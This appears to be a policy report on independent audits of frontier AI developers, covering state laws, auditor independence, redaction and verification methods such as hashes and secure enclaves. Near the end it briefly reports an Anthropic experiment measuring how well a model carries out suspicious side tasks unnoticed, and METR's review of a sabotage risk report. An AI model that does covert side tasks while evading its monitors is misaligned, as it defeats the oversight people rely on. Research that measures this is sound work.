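The law also does not specify how deep the audit must go. One auditor could spend three weeks reading documents and another six months rerunning tests, and both might report substantial compliance. An official reading one of these reports should first check the auditor's methods, which will show whether the work was closer to AAL-1 or AAL-2.

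### How New York lost its audit clause

New York nearly required audits first, and its version would have been stronger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it that March, would have required a yearly independent audit from the day the law took effect and let the attorney general read the unredacted report on request.

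The same section of the bill also required "appropriate safeguards" and banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because the auditor had to assess compliance with the whole section, the audit would have had to cover whether the model was safe enough to release. The bill also required each developer to write its safety protocol in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it.

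The legislature passed a different text in June. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) omits the audit clause and the requirement to write protocols that a third party could check. It kept the ban on unreasonably risky releases, but that was also dropped when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated further changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment then replaced the whole article without restoring the audit.

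The bill texts show that the audit clause was removed before New York's legislature voted, and MultiState also places the removal in an earlier amendment. The NYU Stern Center instead writes that New York initially passed an audit requirement, then quietly removed it after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Industry pressure may still have been the reason, but the texts don't show why the clause was removed.

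California's AI policy working group recommended third-party audits, but SB 53 does not require them, according to MultiState. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it, according to the NYU Stern Center.

### One promise checked at three levels

Suppose a company's framework requires its chief safety officer to read the test results and approve each model in writing before release. Over the past year the company has released 40 models and variants, and the officer never approved four of them.

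An auditor working at AAL-1 would read the rule, check that the officer exists, and ask for the approval of the one model under audit. If the company hands over a signed form dated two days before the launch, the auditor could conclude that the company has such a rule and supplied an approval for this model. The auditor could not say much about the other 39 releases, or be sure that the form wasn't backdated.

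At AAL-2, the auditor would ask for a list of the year's releases and choose some at random. For each one, the auditor would compare the approval time with the deployment logs and check that the officer had received the test results before the approval. The auditor would also interview the officer and the engineers separately to see whether their accounts matched.

The number of releases in the sample matters a lot. If the auditor picks eight of the 40, the chance of catching at least one of the four unapproved releases is

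1 − (32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37) ≈ 61%

so the company would get away with it about four times in ten. With a sample of 20, the chance of catching it rises to about 95%. An auditor who found approvals for all 20 could conclude that the company had probably followed the rule for most of the releases on its list. "We sampled some releases and found no exceptions" would be much weaker, because the reader would not know whether "some" meant three or 30.

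Even the larger sample works only if the list is complete. The company might have left the four unapproved releases off it, perhaps because staff used those models only internally and didn't count them as releases. An auditor at AAL-3 would build an independent list from the deployment logs and computing records, then look for an approval for each model. With continuous access, the auditor could also watch the officer make the decisions. The auditor could then conclude that every model the company put into use had prior approval, assuming nobody had tampered with the logs.

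These findings would not show that the officer was right to approve the models. But an auditor at AAL-2 or above could count how often the officer had refused or delayed a release. A record of forty approvals and no refusals would not prove that the officer approved releases without scrutiny, but it would give an official good reason to ask when the officer had last refused one.

### Whether audits without settled standards become box-ticking

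NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that Illinois was acting too soon, because there were no certified auditors, no established audit methods and no agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center answers that the field has until 2028 to prepare, that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise, and that checking a company against its own framework doesn't require agreement on what a safe model is.

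The trade groups are right about the state of the field. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a familiar phrase in finance, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The researchers also acknowledge that mature standards don't guarantee good audits. Inspectors of American financial auditors have repeatedly complained that the auditors' procedural work risks missing systemic problems.

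The objection is much less convincing for questions of fact. An auditor needs no safety standard to find out whether an officer signed a form before a launch, whether a filter was running in March, or whether a company left five bad results out of its report. The answers would give policymakers a good deal of information they can't get now. Whether the filter was strong enough is a harder question, and two competent auditors might reasonably disagree.

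Vague frameworks are probably a bigger danger than missing standards. The NYU Stern Center gives the example of a company that says it "may also solicit external expert input". The company keeps that promise whether or not it ever consults anyone, so an auditor can only record it as met. A good auditor would list such sentences in the report as commitments that nobody can test. Companies might then be slightly embarrassed by vague wording, which they currently are not.

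Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit but letting auditors choose and change their methods. If a company knew that its auditor would always check the same 30 documents, it could keep those in order and neglect the rest. They recommend that auditors also search for unexpected weaknesses, as security testers do when hired to break into a company's network. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors do. However, when auditors choose their own methods, companies may shop around for a lenient auditor, and readers will find it harder to compare reports.

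The NYU Stern Center suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Even a short document could help, for example by setting a minimum number of release decisions to sample.

### What audits cost

The prices in the table are rough estimates, as Brundage and colleagues stress. Even so, cost is a weak objection to audits for the companies that Illinois covers. A $1 million audit would cost a developer that barely qualifies 0.2% of its revenue, and AAL-3, at $5 million a year, would cost it 1%. A small company near the frontier would find even $300,000 much harder to justify.

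Large developers have more reason to worry about time and secrecy. An audit that lasts months cannot fit into the few weeks before a launch, so auditors will mostly check decisions the company has already made. They will also take up the time of safety staff, who are often busiest just before a release. Each outsider with access to sensitive files could also leak them.

Cooley warns that an audit report describing weaknesses may become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in an investigation or lawsuit. Policymakers may see this as an advantage, but it gives a company a reason to keep the audit narrow and the wording mild. Cooley also advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. Officials should therefore ask whether the company withheld any documents from the auditor because of privilege.

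Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer's first fine for skipping the audit would be no more than the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit, so compliance may depend heavily on fear of bad publicity.

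## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

Under both Illinois's audit law and the White House accord, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, and can choose a different one next time. Pollution control, accounting and aviation offer evidence of what happens when a company has that much influence over its examiner. Several governments have started to write rules to limit this influence in AI.

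### Why an auditor may go easy on its client

An auditor can be lenient without being corrupt. Audits involve many small judgements, such as whether a missing approval counts as a material deviation or whether to ask for another month of logs. An auditor who wants the client to renew the contract will tend to settle these in the client's favour, perhaps without noticing. An auditor who is too harsh may soon lose the client, while the harm from being too lenient comes later, if at all, and falls mostly on other people.

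Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years, so the relationship is worth $1 million. Reporting a serious problem carries a 50% chance of losing the client, for an expected loss of $500,000. Keeping quiet carries a 5% chance of being found out and losing $3 million of other business, for an expected loss of $150,000, so it is the more profitable choice. If a regulator repeated enough of the auditor's checks to raise the chance of discovery to 30%, the expected loss from keeping quiet would rise to $900,000, and reporting the problem would be more profitable. Reporting would also be more profitable if the developer could not replace the auditor.

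Working without a fee only partly solves the problem. An unpaid evaluator such as METR still needs access to frontier models to study them, and the developer decides whether to invite it back.

Leniency makes a pass much less informative. In the earlier example, the auditors passed 40% of non-compliant firms, and a pass raised the policymaker's estimate from 60% to 78%. Now suppose that a lenient auditor passes 90% of non-compliant firms. Out of 100 firms, 57 of the 60 compliant ones still pass, but so do 36 of the other 40:

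(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.57 / 0.93 ≈ 61%

The pass has moved the policymaker's estimate by one percentage point, although the audit may have cost $1 million. If policymakers can't tell whether an auditor is strict, they have to discount even a strict auditor's reports, because for all they know it is lenient.

### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor that passes 90% of non-compliant firms may sound like a caricature, but pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat came close. Many industrial plants there have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), ran a two-year field experiment with 473 of these plants. They randomly left about half of them under the usual system, in which each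 plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. For the rest, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
3. Independent technical teams went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

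Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, while the independent teams found that 59% did. The auditors therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 violators, or about 88%.

Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The improvement was modest, but Duflo and colleagues had changed only the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits or penalties.

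If similar reforms cut the lenient auditor's pass rate for non-compliant firms by four-fifths, from 90% to 18%, a pass would raise the policymaker's estimate that a firm complies from 60% to 89%, rather than to 61%. Nobody knows whether the reforms would work that well for AI.

### What carries over to AI

The incentive to please the client is probably at least as strong in AI. An AI auditor with three clients would lose a large share of its income if one left, while an accounting firm with 500 clients can afford to lose one. The experiment also suggests that governments should change several incentives at once, but it tested the four changes mainly as a package, so it gives limited guidance to a government that could adopt only one.

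Repeating the auditor's checks would work for some parts of an AI audit. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the numbers. Inspectors could likewise check whether an approval came before a launch, or rerun a capability test on a stored copy of the model. But if an auditor concludes that a safeguard is strong enough, there is no correct reading to compare that judgment with. A second auditor might disagree, and a regulator couldn't easily tell which of them had been careless.

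Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and several already work with the companies. Suppose four were qualified, but two were excluded because they had recently worked for the developer. The auditor would then be drawn from the remaining two, and both would know that they were likely to be assigned to the same company again.

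Gujarat also had a regulator with the power to punish polluters, so an honest report gave a plant a reason to clean up. An honest audit of an AI developer would change less if none of its readers could act on it. Illinois's attorney general can at least seek penalties, but the auditors hired under the accord will report to the company's board.

### Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work for Enron. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. If Andersen had lost Enron as a client over a harsh audit, it would have lost more than twice its audit fee. An AI evaluator that also sold a developer monitoring software or safety advice would have the same incentive to be lenient, so officials should look at everything an auditor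 earns from a client.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and an international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. Governments that license private AI auditors could become as dependent on them as the FAA was on Boeing, unless they also employ people who can test a model themselves.

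### Ways to make auditors more independent

The rules governments have adopted so far for AI auditors are mostly the mildest of the available remedies. The most common is a ban on financial interests, such as shares in the client. Illinois has one. Such a ban is clearly worth having, but it would not have fixed the problem in Gujarat, where the ordinary audit fee was enough to corrupt the reports.

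A government can also forbid fees that depend on the result. This stops a company from offering a bonus for a pass, but the company can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Appointing the auditor for a fixed term of, say, five years that the company could not cancel would remove most of that power, at least until the final year.

Assignment by a third party removes it altogether. A public body picks the auditor, by lot or for its expertise, and the developer can object only if the auditor has a conflict of interest, such as ties to a rival. Assignment works best when all the developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their registration schemes, so they have a way to collect the money. The fund would need $10 million a year to pay for ten audits at $1 million each, roughly the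 lowest estimated price of an AAL-2 audit.

Cooling-off periods deal with people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. After Enron, Congress barred an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or a top finance officer had worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The drawback in AI is that few people know how to examine a frontier model, and each ban makes some of them temporarily unavailable.

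Accreditation means an outside body checks an auditor's competence and methods, as it already does for many firms that certify companies against general management standards. This keeps out unqualified auditors but doesn't prevent a skilled auditor from being lenient.

The most ambitious remedy is an "auditor of auditors". Congress created one for financial auditing in 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It registers accounting firms, sets standards, inspects samples of their audits and can fine or suspend them. A compulsory fee on listed companies provides most of its funding, so no single client controls its budget. Its staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The staff choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, much poor work can persist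 despite two decades of supervision, and the public would probably not have known about it without the inspections.

### How independent verification organisations work

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body, approved by government, that checks whether AI systems meet publicly set safety standards. The non-profit Fathom has promoted the idea for two years. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the aim is for a system's builder, its tester and the body that sets the standard to be three separate entities. The process has six main steps:

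1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as preventing injuries or damage to property.
2. Private organisations apply for approval and explain what they would measure and how.
3. The government approves the ones it considers competent and independent.
4. A developer chooses an approved verifier and submits a model. In most versions of the idea, this is voluntary.
5. The verifier tests the model, tells the developer what to correct, and grants or refuses verification. It checks again if the model changes materially.
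6. The government supervises the verifiers and can withdraw its approval.

A verified developer gets a seal to show its customers and usually some help if someone sues it. Few companies will volunteer for verification if the legal benefit is small, but a large one gives them more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

The separation between tester and standard-setter can also be weaker in practice than in theory. In Connecticut, which has enacted the most detailed version, each would-be verifier must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the metrics and targets for measuring it, and the state only approves or rejects the application. A small consumer protection department may find it hard to argue with a specialist about how much biological risk is acceptable, so the verifiers could end up writing much of the standard themselves.

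### What is law and what is still a proposal

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it does | Must developers use a verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Lets the state designate IVOs | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Creates a registry and rules of conduct for AI auditors | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222, section 47 | Enacted; pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | Lets the state approve up to five IVOs | No |
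| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | Enacted, but orders only a study | Tells a state commission to evaluate the idea | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Would have a federal body license IVOs | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. A verifier can charge the developer market rates but cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, and it must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. It must report each year on its methods, its governance and any changes in its funding. It doesn't have to disclose how many companies it passed, the figure that would best help outsiders spot a lenient verifier.

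SB 813 became much weaker in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have given certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to rebut in court. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. In another version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, a new state commission would have published minimum standards for assessing AI systems and a more advanced safety tier. Legislators dropped the commission, and the agency must instead convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

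AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not examine their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's monitoring system could not later audit it. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked at the company and was materially responsible for the subject of the audit. Every audit report must describe gaps in the auditor's evidence and access.

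The rule about leaving for a job with the client is much weaker. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating the day after signing a favourable report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates if they break the law.

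The registry also does little to test auditors before they start work. They must list their certifications and submit their operating procedures, but the act doesn't require them to pass an examination. The agency may investigate reported misconduct, but the act doesn't provide for routine inspections. A lenient audit may never produce a complaint, because the client is pleased with the report and outsiders haven't seen the evidence. The financial oversight board and the Gujarat experiment both go further than California, because they check work that nobody has complained about.

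CIO Dive reported that OpenAI called the California laws a step in the right direction but would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationwide. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the laws a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. For now, a developer can comply with both laws without hiring an auditor.

**Connecticut.** Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), passed as HB 5222, establishes the state's pilot. It repealed and replaced an earlier version in SB 5, to which the pilot is sometimes wrongly attributed. The Department of Consumer Protection will run the pilot with whatever money it has available.

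The department can withdraw a verifier's approval if its process proves ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes the kind of harm the process was supposed to prevent and this exposes a material flaw in the verifier's methods. That gives verifiers some reason to be strict. But several years could pass between a lenient decision and a visible harm, and the rarest and most serious harms might not occur during the pilot.

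According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a company can use its verification as evidence when a private person sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the case concerns a risk that the verifier checked. The company loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. It can never use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. This seems a sensible compromise, because a lenient pass cannot protect a company from the state.

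The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. By then the verifiers may have finished few assessments, so the first evaluation will probably provide better evidence of how many companies volunteered than of whether verification made their models safer.

Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a law in April 2026 that directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for these organisations. Virginia has not approved any verifiers or set rules for them, so Fathom's (2026) description of it as the first state to advance the idea through legislation is true only in a narrow sense.

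Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Under the draft, the director of CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, would license and oversee verifiers, and large frontier developers would have to hire them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The verifiers would assess whether a developer's safety framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). This is much harder than checking whether the developer followed the framework, which is most of what an Illinois auditor will do.

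IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the draft would require audits twice a year and give the verifiers a liability shield. The shield might help attract verifiers to work that insurers could be reluctant to cover. It would also remove one penalty for careless approvals, so the public would rely more heavily on CAISI's willingness to revoke licences. Congress has not passed the draft, which was not among the three main AI proposals before it in December.

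None of the enacted measures has a public body assign auditors to developers, and none pools the developers' fees. The federal draft would also have developers hire their own verifiers.

### Government auditors or supervised private ones

Government auditors don't have to worry about losing a client. They can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and a legislature can give them power to demand documents. They can also publish findings that embarrass developers, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. But they still face political pressure, since an administration can cut their budget or use an audit against a company it dislikes. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 made that a realistic concern.

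Supporters of private verifiers mainly argue that governments lack the necessary skills and move too slowly. Trahan's office calls private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private organisations can also pay specialists more than a civil service can, and developers bear the cost. Several verifiers may also find problems that a single public office would miss. These are persuasive reasons for private organisations to do most of the testing, but they are much less persuasive about who should appoint the testers, because a private verifier would be just as agile if a public body had assigned it.

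The best arrangement is probably private auditors, with a public body that assigns them and has enough technical staff to repeat a sample of their work. CAISI already tests models, so it could plausibly take on that role. If CAISI only issued licences and read reports, it would risk repeating the FAA's mistake.

### Competition to be lenient

The main fear about a market in verification is that verifiers will compete for clients by being easy to satisfy. Credit ratings are a worrying precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US government had officially recognised those agencies, but this did not keep their ratings reliable. Moody's, one of the largest, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry.

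Letting firms choose their verifier can make a pass weaker evidence even if no verifier lowers its standards. Suppose that each verifier wrongly passes 40% of non-compliant firms, as in the original example, and that their mistakes are independent. A non-compliant firm that could try three verifiers and publish only the best result would get a pass 78% of the time. With five, the most that Connecticut can approve, it would get one 92% of the time. A policymaker who knew that firms could try five should raise a 60% estimate that a firm complies only to about 62% after a pass, almost as small an increase as with the lenient auditor.

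The effect would be smaller in practice, because verifiers' mistakes would not be independent and changing verifier takes time and money. Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they engaged, including any whose work they stopped early, would reduce it further. Connecticut requires companies to take part in a way that is transparent to the public, and its officials could interpret this to include such disclosures.

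Verifiers also have a reason to be strict, because a seal that everyone can get is worth little to customers. But this helps only if customers can tell a strict verifier from a lenient one. Publishing pass rates and the results of government re-checks would make that much easier.

### Independence under the White House accord

The auditors hired under the accord will be the first to face these pressures. In *Schellman CEO*, a November opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow audit scope and then reports favourably on those controls.

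The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services. The firm would probably gain customers if the government required the qualifications and accreditation that Desai recommends. But the accord's text supports the criticism, and Desai also concedes that assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls, aren't qualified to judge everything, and neither are technical evaluators, who understand how models behave.

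Until the signatories agree on common rules, an official can ask each company how it chose its auditor, how many others it approached and what else it pays that auditor to do. The official can also ask whether the auditor helped design the controls and whether the company can dismiss the auditor before it reports.

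## Verifying claims without exposing secrets

Checking a safety claim requires details, some of which are dangerous or valuable. Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a pathogen. Someone checking that figure would need the test requests, the filter's settings and the 1% of requests that got through, which amount to a list of working attacks. Brundage and colleagues call this problem the "transparency-security trade-off", a term from arms control, where the details that prove a country is keeping a treaty are often military secrets.

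Evaluators also have secrets, especially their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator has no privacy from the company, so a good method often has to protect both sides' secrets.

### Who should see what

Brundage and colleagues suggest issuing an audit report in several versions. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. Other government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public could get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. That statement matters because someone who reads only the summary can't tell what it leaves out.

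The evidence behind the report can be divided in a similar way. This is one reasonable division:

| Information | Who outside the company should normally see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, type of test, number of attempts, results, auditor's methods and conclusions | Everyone | Readers need these to judge a claim, and they give an attacker little help |
| Internal objections to a release, details of incidents | Regulator and auditor | Staff may stop writing down objections if they expect to read them in the news |
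| Working ways past a safeguard | Regulator and auditor, then the public once the company has fixed them | Attackers could use them at once |
| Questions and answers from tests on biological weapons | Specialist auditors and officials | The answers could teach someone to make a weapon |
| Training methods and computing records | Auditor | Rivals could copy them |
| Model weights, passwords and encryption keys | Nobody | Auditors can test a model on the company's servers without taking a copy |

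A regulator that repeats a sample of the auditor's checks would need the auditor's level of access for that sample.

### Reading under supervision

Companies already show outsiders sensitive files during mergers, and Brundage and colleagues describe two methods that AI developers could copy. A "clean room" is a closed-off physical or digital space for studying confidential material, and a "clean team" is a group of people who see the material but stay out of any decision where that knowledge would give them a conflict of interest. A developer can also lend auditors monitored computers, or divide the files so that no single auditor sees everything.

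Evaluators take their own precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels, ranging from public to off-limits even to most METR staff. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

An Illinois law gives auditors broad access to a developer's files but lets the developer set security conditions. The developer can require auditors to read the files on its premises, restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material, and impose confidentiality terms. These conditions must serve one of a few purposes, such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

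The developer can redact its published documents where necessary on much the same grounds, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the redacted text for five years. It must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. If the auditor's notes and working papers reach state officials, the public can't obtain them through a records request.

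Each of these protections is reasonable, but a developer could combine them to make an audit very difficult. An auditor can't compare 40 release approvals with the deployment logs from memory, so a ban on notes would in practice limit the audit to a few releases. Allowing auditors to take notes that stay in the building would protect the files almost as well. Officials should check the methods section of the auditor's report for any restrictions on how the auditor worked.

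### How companies can abuse redaction

A company can redact a passage to avoid embarrassment and label it a trade secret, and the public can't check. Loosely defined grounds for redaction make this easier. Illinois has a closed list of grounds, whereas Anthropic names four in its Responsible Scaling Policy (legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy) but adds that its reasons are not limited to these. Anthropic does promise to disclose that each redaction exists.

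Illinois also has a check on redactions. The yearly audit covers the section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so the auditor should examine whether the developer's redactions to its framework and release reports were necessary. But the developer redacts the audit report itself only after the auditor has finished, so no outsider would review those redactions until the following year's audit, if then.

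The best example of such a check is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed how much the five redacted passages covered, whether the stated reasons for redacting them were right, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property. METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. But it concluded that publishing all five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

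Any auditor could also add a short statement about whether the redacted material matters to its conclusions, without revealing a secret. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that, except where noted, the redacted material contained nothing important to its conclusions.

Reviewing redactions doesn't catch information that a company never put in its report. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments, which measured how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. The risk report didn't mention them, so there was no redaction to show that something was missing. METR was able to publish this, but it did not review whether the report should have included everything Anthropic had disclosed in private.

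### Six technical methods

Supervised reading still requires the public to trust the readers. Technical methods can replace some of that trust, and audits at the two highest AI Assurance Levels would depend on these methods.

Several of these methods use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single character gives a completely different code. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

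| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What outsiders must still trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A secret document | A published hash | That the developer has no rival document it could show instead | Ready |
| Secure hardware | An encrypted model and an encrypted test | A score that the chip has signed, tied to that model and test | The maker of the hardware | Works for small models |
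| Statistical signature | The same prompts, sent to two models | A measure of how much their answers differ | That the developer doesn't treat the auditor's prompts specially | Usable, but with poorly understood limits |
| Tamper-evident log | Records of events as they happen | A chain of hashes that exposes later changes | That someone records every event truthfully | Ready for single systems, not for a whole company |
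| Computing-power account | Lists of chips and records of their use | The amount of computing that the company can't explain | That the list of chips is complete | Partly developed |
| Proof of training | Training data, settings and saved versions of the model | Evidence that the declared training produced the model | That the developer trained no other model elsewhere | Research |

### A commitment to a pass mark

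Suppose a developer plans to test version 7 of its model on 400 biology tasks and decides that the model passes if it solves no more than 20% of them. Before testing, the developer writes the plan and the pass mark in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash. The model then solves 92 tasks, or 23%, and fails.

The hash stops the developer from pretending that the pass mark had always been 25%. The developer has to show the auditor a file that produces the published code, and a file with "25%" in it would produce a different one. The developer could cheat only by preparing two files with the same hash in advance. For SHA-256, a standard type of hash, finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten trillion years for a machine that tried a billion billion files a second.

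The random number keeps the plan secret until the developer shows it to the auditor. Without that number, an outsider who had guessed everything except the pass mark could hash 101 versions of the file, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, and see which one matched.

The hash would match even if the test were poor, for example because the tasks were so hard that even a dangerous model would solve fewer than 20% of them, or because they had little to do with making a weapon. The developer might also have published a second hash, for a plan with a pass mark of 25%, and shown the auditor only that plan. A single public register would help if companies had to reveal the plan behind every hash by a fixed date and officials treated any withheld plan as a failed test.

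A published hash of a test plan proves only that the plan existed by a certain date, so the developer could secretly run the test first and write the plan afterwards. An auditor can prevent this by writing new questions and withholding them until the developer has published the hash. Scientists register their plans before some experiments for similar reasons, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors do the same.

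### Secure hardware

Some computers can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program by its hash. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to build a system for testing models:

1. The enclave starts and proves which program it is running.
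2. The developer encrypts its model so that only the enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. If the developer also serves customers from an enclave, each customer can get signed proof that an answer came from the model with that score.

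Neither side sees the other's secrets. The last step also shows that the tested model is the one on sale, which outside evaluators usually can't prove.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, using Amazon's enclaves and 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They had to compress the model to fit it in memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip.

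The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. (The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The enclave itself only about doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Speed is a bigger obstacle than price. At the measured rates, a test that produced 500,000 tokens would cost only $29 but take over three days instead of 41 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to perhaps five times with graphics chips that support secure computing.

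Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack such systems. Running the test on hardware from several makers would give outsiders more reason to believe the score, but the model or the questions could then leak from more places.

Researchers disagree about whether secure hardware can handle large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls running the whole process there impractical because of limited memory and slow speeds. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes running finished models there as more feasible, citing a Microsoft service that already does this and lets anyone check which versions of the model and its instructions Microsoft has approved.

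Recent trials suggest that claims can be verified without exposing secrets, at least for smaller models. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used OpenMined's PySyft software to try a test designed to keep each side's secrets from the other. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes it as a small-scale pilot on Nvidia's H100 chips. The pilot used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and public biology questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

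In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a more realistic trial, which tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions. Its partners were OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmarking group MLCommons and AVERI, the organisation where Brundage works. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this a first, which seems fair, although Flash Lite models are among Google's smallest. The US standards agency NIST has also agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

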